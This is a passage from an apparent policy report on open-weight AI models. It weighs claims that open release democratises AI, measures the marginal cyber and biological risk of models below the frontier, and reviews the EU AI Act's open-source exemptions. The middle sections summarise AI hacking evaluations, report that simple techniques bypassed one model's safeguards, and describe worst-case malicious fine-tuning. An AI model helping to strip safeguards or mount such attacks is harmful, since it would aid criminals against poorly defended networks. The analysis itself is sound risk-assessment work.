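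The evidence from poorer countries is limited. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes its Qwen models through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. This shows Alibaba has a way to sell there, but not how many people benefit. A business that rents Qwen from Alibaba's cloud also depends on Alibaba much as it would on a closed developer, unless it moves its copy elsewhere.

### Wider development

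Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generator company Stability AI, argued that everyone should be able to build AI for themselves, because only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. The best evidence that open release spreads influence over AI comes from a study by Longpre and colleagues of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models made by companies accounted for about 70% of downloads before 2022, but only 37% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models made by unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

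Developers in India accounted for 3.4% of downloads of models created in the last year of the study, more than those in France and Germany combined. No African or Latin American country was among the ten largest sources, though some of the unaffiliated individuals may live in those regions.

Most of these newcomers adapt models that someone else trained. Some compress a large model so that it runs on ordinary machines, and three groups that do this accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Others make adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. In a table of derived models from Hugging Face, adapters make up 94,320 of the 134,553 models based on Qwen.

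Adapting a model is cheap enough for volunteers to share the work. Lee and colleagues describe a forum member who fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights.

Hugging Face (2026) reports that South Korea's government chose five organisations in 2025 to build competitive national models, and that three Korean models were trending on the site at once the following February. It also finds that models tend to get the most use in the region where they were made, partly because they suit local languages. Such projects need more than open weights. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, with funding from the French government and coordination by Hugging Face.

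The models these people adapt come from very few companies. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration by squaring each developer's share of downloads and adding the results. Ten developers with 10% each would score 0.1, and a single developer with all the downloads would score 1. The score fell steeply after 2022, when Stable Diffusion drew in thousands of amateurs, but began to rise again in 2025.

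New language models are built on an even more concentrated set of base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that in February 2026, 69% of the new models derived from them were based on Qwen. Qwen's share alone would contribute 0.48 (0.69²) on the same scale.

No company has kept the largest share of new derived models for long. Mistral had 57% in December 2023, and Meta led with 44% in August 2024. A newcomer can overtake the leader within about a year. That is encouraging for competition, but at any one time a large share of the people who adapt models depend on one company's choices.

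Alibaba exaggerates its lead. It claims three billion Qwen downloads and more than 300,000 derived models, whereas Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derived models, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Even the lower download figure is almost five times Google's 418 million. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because automated software downloads small models repeatedly, while a company that serves a model to millions of customers may download it once.

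### Shared profits

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has said that AI will have failed if most of its value goes to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Open weights spread some of that value, mainly by lowering prices. The research that Longpre and colleagues cite gives closed models 80% of usage but 95% of revenue. Closed models therefore earn almost five times as much per unit of use:

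(0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.20) = 4.75

Some of this difference reflects better models and easier products. The rest is money that users of open models save.

These savings are different from a share of the profits. When hosts compete until prices are close to cost, neither they nor the developer earn much from the model, though chip companies still do. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA also make money by selling fine-tuned models and setting up private systems for businesses, but only people with the right skills can do this. Developers may also start to charge once others depend on them. TNW reports that Alibaba wants the heaviest users of its open models to pay.

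A government could tax AI companies and redistribute the money to reach people who don't use AI. Seger and colleagues also discuss the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by a company to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceed a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. A closed developer could make this promise as easily as an open one.

### A share in decisions

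Publishing weights gives users control over their own copies. But governance, as Seger and colleagues use the term, also covers decisions that affect everybody, such as whether to publish a dangerous model, and developers usually make those alone. Mostaque defended open release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he was justifying a decision his own company had made, and that he didn't discuss who should make it.

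An open release can take a decision away from voters. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA thought that companies published weights partly to get ahead of legislation, because a law is hard to enforce once everyone has the model. Keeping a technique closed doesn't guarantee public control either. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that adapts image generators, citing the risk of misleading pictures. Eleven days later, one person had reproduced it for Stable Diffusion, and then made the reproduction public.

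Companies can consult the public without publishing weights. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives two early examples, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which asked members of the public to help write principles for a chatbot. Meta was publishing its leading models at the time and Anthropic was not. A company can ignore the results of its consultation, but open weights give people no say over how their employer or government uses a model on them.

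Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence over the other three meanings, because wide access is democratic only if the people it affects would choose it. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when the speaker only means that more people can get a model.

### The critics' case

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against these claims in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that openness can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But a model is only one of the things needed to build and sell AI, and a few large companies control most of the others. These companies hold the best data and can pay people to label it. They own or rent the data centres, and they reach customers through their own clouds and apps. Meta and Google also created the standard programming tools, PyTorch and TensorFlow respectively. Someone who downloads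 a model gets none of these resources. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, even the most open releases don't democratise research and development, which still require a data centre's worth of computing power.

Widder, Whittaker and West also argue that openness can strengthen large companies. Outsiders who build on a company's free tools improve them without pay and make products that fit its systems, so the company can shape the market. It can also cite openness when it lobbies against regulation, and describe rules that would limit its own power as a threat to small developers.

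Much of the evidence fits their account. Hugging Face acknowledges that most open models work best on Nvidia's chips, and that closed companies' greater computing power limits what open developers can do. Companies also share less about their training data. Models whose training data was publicly available made up 79% of downloads in 2022, but about 39% by 2025. Because Amazon and Microsoft host open models, customers who leave a closed developer may still be paying one of the largest technology companies.

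Supporters have good replies to parts of this. Customers are better off with several hosts than with a single supplier, even if all the hosts are large. The rapid turnover among leading open models suggests no company has yet used openness to lock in developers for long. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA understand why companies give models away and don't mind, so long as both sides benefit.

Supporters also argue that regulation could benefit large companies more than openness does. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn that closed developers could use safety rules to keep competitors from releasing models. That risk is a reason to design rules carefully, but it doesn't address Widder, Whittaker and West's main point. Open weights have made it much easier to adapt a model but have done little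 to help anyone train a competitive one from scratch.

### Influence for Chinese developers

Chinese companies have gained the most from wider use of open models, though the size of their lead depends on the measure. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted models in research papers, while the other sources in the table used records from Hugging Face or OpenRouter.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Chinese share |
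|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models of every kind | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from its site | Year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models | Nov 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open-weight models in papers that used one model family | 2026 | 60.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | New models derived from leading language models | Feb 2026 | 70% |
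| Lambert and Brand | Text processed by the top ten open models on OpenRouter | Jan 2026 | 72.7% |

The first figure is low partly because it includes image generators and counts repackaged copies of Qwen under whoever repackaged them. American developers had 15.8% by the same measure.

This lead matters because Chinese developers must follow their government's content rules, and CAISI found in tests that some of their models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Willison quotes Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for more American open models, as saying many companies can't use Chinese models even on their own servers. Without the training data, they can't rule out hidden flaws in the code a model writes, or "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems".

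The lead may also reinforce itself. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes how free weights and low prices attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) says Beijing wants to help write the international rules for AI as its models catch up.

However, a Chinese developer can't read what users type into a copy on the users' own servers, or turn that copy off. Users who know about a bias can fine-tune it away. They can also choose a model from outside China, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Six months after its release, that model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age, according to Lambert and Brand.

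However, an open model makes its users independent of the supplier only for a while. In July 2026 Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones (TNW, *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*). Under the plan Forkast reports, developers of basic open models would only have to file a notice, more advanced models would need a security review, and the government could keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones. Interest in an open model on Hugging Face lasts only about six weeks on average, so a company that wants to stay current depends on its supplier's future releases almost as much as a customer of a closed model does.

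### Antitrust relief in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models largely because American companies release open models irregularly, which makes them hard to plan around. Leading American labs don't release even their older models, partly because they fear rivals will train on the outputs. The institute's October 2026 proposal would give these labs a reason to release them.

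The labs want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as always illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Lawfare cites an agreement among labs to pause development as a hard case. Felstead (2025) warns that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good.

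Labs would publish capable, independently evaluated models on a schedule and, in exchange, get protection from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. They could work together at the frontier, and everyone else would get a steady supply of American models somewhat below it. Hosting companies would compete to offer these models, as they now do with Chinese ones.

The exchange would work only if labs valued the protection more than the sales they would lose. If a lab would lose $300 million in revenue by publishing last year's model, and the freedom to cooperate was worth $100 million to it, it would turn down the offer. Labs that accepted would have an incentive to publish the weakest model that counted as "capable", so Congress or a regulator would have to define the word and keep the definition up to date. Much would also depend on what happened after a failed evaluation, because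 a lab would press the evaluator for a pass if failing ended its protection, and might not mind failing if it didn't.

The proposal would also let the most powerful AI companies coordinate more closely, which works against spreading influence. The dangers Felstead lists include agreements to limit output or divide up markets. An exemption that covered only security work would reduce this risk, but regulators would have to check that the companies kept to it. *Position* (2025) proposes instead that governments require frontier labs to release small "analog" models. Governments would not have to give the labs anything in return, but the labs would resist this more.

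### Which meanings the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that open release lets more people develop AI, as long as development means adapting existing models. Hundreds of thousands of derived models exist, and individuals now account for more downloads than companies. The case that it widens use is reasonably good for businesses and skilled hobbyists, who have gained privacy, lower prices and some protection against losing access. It is much weaker for the general public and poorer countries. Open weights have saved users money, but there is little evidence that they have spread profits widely. They also give people almost no say in decisions about AI beyond their own copies.

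The best-supported benefits don't require frontier models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion weights made up about 75% of downloads, so an exemption below the frontier would cover most of the models that people adapt. Legislators who mainly want to spread profits or decision-making would do better with taxes, competition law and public consultation.

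## Whether models below the frontier add risk

The best-supported benefits of open release come from models below the frontier, so the case for exempting them is strong if they also add little to the harm people can already do with other tools. Researchers call the risk a release adds its marginal risk.

### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

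1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and other tools.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that many had left out some steps. This partly explained why researchers disagreed about how dangerous open models were. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

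An official using the method in July 2026, just before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, might consider a small criminal gang that has broken into one computer at a company and wants to take over the whole network. Gangs did this long before language models existed, and Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the bugs that the most advanced models were finding. The gang could also download GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier. The company's existing defences include software updates, alarms and staff who watch the network.

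The joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI provide evidence on what Kimi K3 would add. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released models, all closed, had done before. The agencies also tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into exploits (working attacks). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models gained it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

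A model well below the frontier can still be the most useful one a criminal can get. Kimi K3 adds nothing compared with the best closed models, but the agencies switched off those models' safeguards for the tests, and the gang can't do that. Its real alternative is the best model that will help it, which might be GLM-5.2 or a closed model whose safeguards it can get past. Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 adds six steps and an occasional complete attack.

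The last two steps of the method reduce the estimate. The simulated network had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The agencies concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. Ordinary security measures can protect companies against this, though many small companies haven't taken them. The official could reasonably conclude that Kimi K3 adds some risk for those companies but little for others.

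### How far open models trail

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open model reaching it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed estimate for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

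Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures general ability by combining many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, so on this measure the lag had grown slightly while the lag in hacking shrank. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2's general ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

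Two more estimates concern hacking. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human, put open models 5.7 months behind. Barry applied Epoch AI's method to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
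| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| The Decoder | Hacking tasks rated by human time | 5.7 |
| Barry | Combined hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, best open models of early 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |

These figures agree fairly well, considering how differently the researchers measured. However, they all measure how old a closed model was when an open model matched it. Legislators and defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens. *How far behind are open models?* explains the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. That figure could describe the gap when o1-preview came out or the gap when R1 did, and the two differ if the gap is changing.

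According to the same analysis, the first model to pass a given score has often done so partly through a little luck. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances at a lucky score, which may make the lag look longer than it is. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

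### Dangerous models that are still below the frontier

If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability at time T, and open models lag closed ones by L, an open model will reach that level at about T + L. It will be as dangerous as the closed model was at T, but it will rank below the frontier because closed models will have improved by then.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, they would match its hacking ability between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

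Open models might take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview, because it was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models kept improving at their previous pace, they would need those seven months on top of the usual lag and would catch up between March and June 2027. UK AISI warns that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

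On either calculation, the best closed models would be four to seven months ahead when the open model arrived. A law that exempted every open model at least two months behind the frontier would exempt that model. If the lag never fell below two months, the law would never apply to an open model, however dangerous open models became.

An exemption based on rank could still be safe if defenders used the lag between frontier and open models to protect themselves against each new ability. If they need longer than the lag, they are exposed until they finish. For example, if hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software and the lag is five months, they are exposed for seven months to attackers whom no developer can monitor or cut off.

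Anthropic tried to use this time through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But somebody then has to write a fix for each one, and users have to install it. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A skilled person might have managed this without AI, so the result doesn't by itself measure marginal risk, but it suggests that software companies should shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

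### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reports that the improvement came from further training of the same underlying model. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that UK AISI and CAISI had used.

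Z.ai held back the weights and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI and Z.ai co-wrote a risk framework that presents this release as an example of good practice. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies.

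On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models that were nearly as good at hacking as the best available. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after evaluating the model with its partners for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

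On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In Anthropic's report of 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 "significantly increase[s] the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

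The marginal risk of an open-weight model below the frontier depends partly on how well closed models resist misuse. If criminals could easily get Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol to help them, an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 would add little risk. Anthropic tested its own safeguards against a few simple techniques, so its results are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, but less of it. Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once. Pogorelec reports that it refused none and that the result was Irregular's strongest for an open model. Irregular first saw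 similar progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Anthropic's report revived the argument between Huang and Amodei over open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper on open-sourcing highly capable models. She said the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent power from becoming too concentrated. That may be a good reason to accept some risk from models like GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

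### What defenders gain

Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in real software and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Once a developer fixes a flaw, attackers can't use it, whichever model they have.

However, defenders' gains, like the risks, should be compared with what existing tools already offer. A large bank or software company can already use a closed model, perhaps with special access to its hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 mainly gives such a company lower costs, more privacy and protection from refusals. It may help a criminal more, because closed developers try to keep criminals out. Small companies, volunteers who maintain free software, and organisations in countries without special access gain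 more than the bank, but they often lack the staff to act on what the model finds.

Low prices help both attackers and defenders. UK AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model of about the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The savings let attackers try more targets and defenders search more code, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders still have to repair the flaws they find.

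GLM-5.3 may also be worse at finding new flaws than its scores suggest. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. If memory explains much of the score, GLM-5.3 will be less useful to both attackers and defenders on unfamiliar code.

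Tse and colleagues say the overall effect of open release on risk depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers' abilities. Nobody has measured this for GLM-5.3. Measuring it would require records of how many flaws defenders repaired with the model and how many attacks criminals made with it, which Z.ai can't collect from downloaded copies.

### Safeguards after release

A developer can try to make a published model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests or to lose dangerous knowledge. So far, neither kind of training has lasted well. Tse and colleagues report that people can often undo current methods with little effort, and that some methods that seemed to erase knowledge had only hidden it. Developers' tests can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

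Casper and colleagues think that, with enough effort, someone can undo the safeguards on any open model. The realistic aim is to make this hard enough that few people try. Thousands of language models with their safeguards deliberately disabled are already public. In some tests, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

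Tse and colleagues cite evidence that safeguards such as refusals make a bigger difference to a model's dangerous abilities as the model gets larger. They recommend judging an open model by the most a skilled, well-funded group could get out of it, and they want developers to treat open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones.

OpenAI ran such a worst-case test before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. It did slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to change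 much. OpenAI used the results in deciding to publish.

This test is better than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions, because it covers what an attacker might do after downloading the weights. OpenAI also has more expertise and computing power than nearly any criminal group. But it was judging its own product by its own definition of danger, and the weights will stay public as attackers' tools improve. The test shows that a developer can check whether a particular model adds risk, but not that every model below the frontier would pass.

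Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mostly from well-funded groups, because modifying and running them takes expensive computers and skill. A smaller model is less capable but easier for a lone criminal to use. Bommasani and colleagues singled out modified open image generators in 2023, and Casper and colleagues report that these have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

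### Biological weapons

Evidence about hacking is of little help in judging biological risks, because defences in biology are slower and a single successful attack could kill many people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out in testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But most such tests consist of questions, and knowing the answers is only part of laboratory work.

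In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They asked 153 novices to carry out tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either mid-2025 AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

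The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference close to statistical significance. Only nine people in the trial completed the core set of tasks, so it could have missed even a fairly large benefit. The results make it unlikely that AI models of that time turned most novices into competent virologists, but they can't exclude a modest improvement.

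If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in general ability, the best of them reached the level of mid-2025 closed models around the beginning of 2026, so the trial's result is reassuring about open models of that generation. It is much less reassuring about the strongest open models of December 2026, which are almost a year more advanced. It also does not show how much models help trained biologists, who might benefit more than novices do.

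### Many small increases

Comparing each release only with the tools already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the previous one did, and regulators object only to increases above 10%. They would approve every release, and after ten releases attackers would be 63% more effective (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative increase regularly to address this problem.

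On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June 2026 and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that it was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site. An official who compared Kimi K3 only with GLM-5.2 would have seen a modest increase, and could have used Kimi K3 as the baseline for judging GLM-5.3 a few weeks later.

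Regulators could instead compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. They would notice the total, but might block a release when doing so would achieve little. Once nine of the ten models are public, withholding the tenth prevents only the last 5%. The ordinary comparison is therefore the right one for deciding whether to publish a single model. But an exemption covers every future model that qualifies, so legislators should estimate what attackers could do if developers published all of them.

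That estimate also depends on what other countries do. If Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 anyway, an American model that is weaker at hacking adds almost nothing to the danger, and heavy obligations on its developer would prevent little harm. This is the best argument for exempting such models, but it holds only if nobody can influence what Z.ai publishes next. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds, so governments may have some chance of agreeing on tests before the next release.

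## What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's main AI law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, already includes a narrow exemption for some open-source AI. The exemption spares some developers paperwork, but doesn't excuse developers of the most advanced models from testing them.

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, each with its own open-source exemption. A model such as GLM-5.3 is a set of weights, while a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

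### Open-source systems

Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts AI systems with free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education, policing and border control. It also applies to systems that fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which requires developers to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output.

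These exceptions cover most of what the Act regulates. Someone who publishes open-source software for ranking job applicants must meet the same requirements as a company that sells such software. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but companies that sell spam filters have few duties under the Act anyway. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

Article 50 also requires developers of AI generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. As Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023, open developers can't guarantee that the marking will survive once users change the model.

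### Open-source models

The Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, images or video. Training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about a quarter of that, so research models of this size usually fall outside the rules altogether. The Commission changed an earlier proposed threshold because it would have covered models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research.

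The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the main duties. Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from two of them, and Article 54(6) exempts them from a third duty.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
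| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Authorities can ask to see the technical documentation, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes its evaluation results. Open-source developers don't have to write it because legislators assumed that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes it transparent. Legislators still required a copyright policy and a summary of the training data because the weights reveal little about that data.

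The last row of the table covers most of the heavy duties. These do not apply to developers whose models have no systemic risk, whether the models are open-source or closed. The Act therefore comes close to what critics of an open-source exemption want, since the heavy duties depend on how advanced a model is and not on whether people can download it. Supporters of an exemption usually accept light duties and object to heavy ones, but the EU's open-source exemption removes only light ones.

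Article 25(4), a less well-known provision, could cause trouble for open developers. It requires companies that make high-risk systems to have a written agreement with their suppliers about the information and technical help they need. It exempts free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require the developer of a free model to sign an agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk product, including companies it has never heard of. The rule won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

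### Systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before training starts.

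The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), safeguards are not a reason to exclude a model. A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, still has the duties, though this training may help it fulfil them.

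The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of registered users, which is a poor measure for open models because nobody has to register to run a downloaded copy. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

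The open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk because published weights, though they may make some documentation unnecessary, don't show that anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities or reduced the risks.

The Act's definition combines the two meanings of "frontier". The presumption uses a fixed amount of computation, while the underlying test compares a model with the current best. The Commission says explicitly that "high-impact capabilities" are not a fixed level, and it expects the standard to rise as models improve.

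This could let a dangerous open model avoid the heavy duties. Suppose a developer trains one with 2 × 10^25 operations, and it matches the best closed model of seven months earlier. The developer has to notify the Commission, but can argue that newer models are much more capable. If the Commission agrees, the heavy duties end and the open-source relief returns. This could happen even if the model has the hacking abilities that worried governments seven months earlier, because the legal test compares the model with its rivals instead of assessing how much harm it could do. The argument might still fail, since the Commission would also consider how far the model exceeded the computation threshold.

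For an open model with systemic risk, the duties work best before release. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission can order the developer to recall the model, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

### Which licences qualify

The Act requires a "free and open-source licence" but doesn't list the licences that qualify. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission explains how it will decide which ones do. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

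A licence must let anyone obtain the model, use it, modify it and pass it on, with or without changes. The developer can require users to give credit or to share modified versions on similar terms. It can also check users' identities for security, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

The licence must generally allow any use, but the Commission accepts restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Commission's test is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative's definition. A licence like BLOOM's, which White and colleagues didn't count as open, might pass it.

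The developer also can't charge for the model. The European Commission interprets charging broadly:

- A developer that lets academics use the model for free but makes businesses pay is charging.
- So is one that offers the model only on its own website and shows users advertisements there.
- Requiring users to hand over personal data counts as well, unless the developer needs the data purely for security.
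- Optional paid services don't count, even if they include a premium version of the model, so long as the free version remains fully usable.

Many companies can therefore profit from an open model and still qualify. For example, renting out computers to run Ergo does not by itself disqualify Amazon from the relief. Whether Ergo qualifies depends on Amazon's licence terms and on whether the model has systemic risk.

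### Three licences compared

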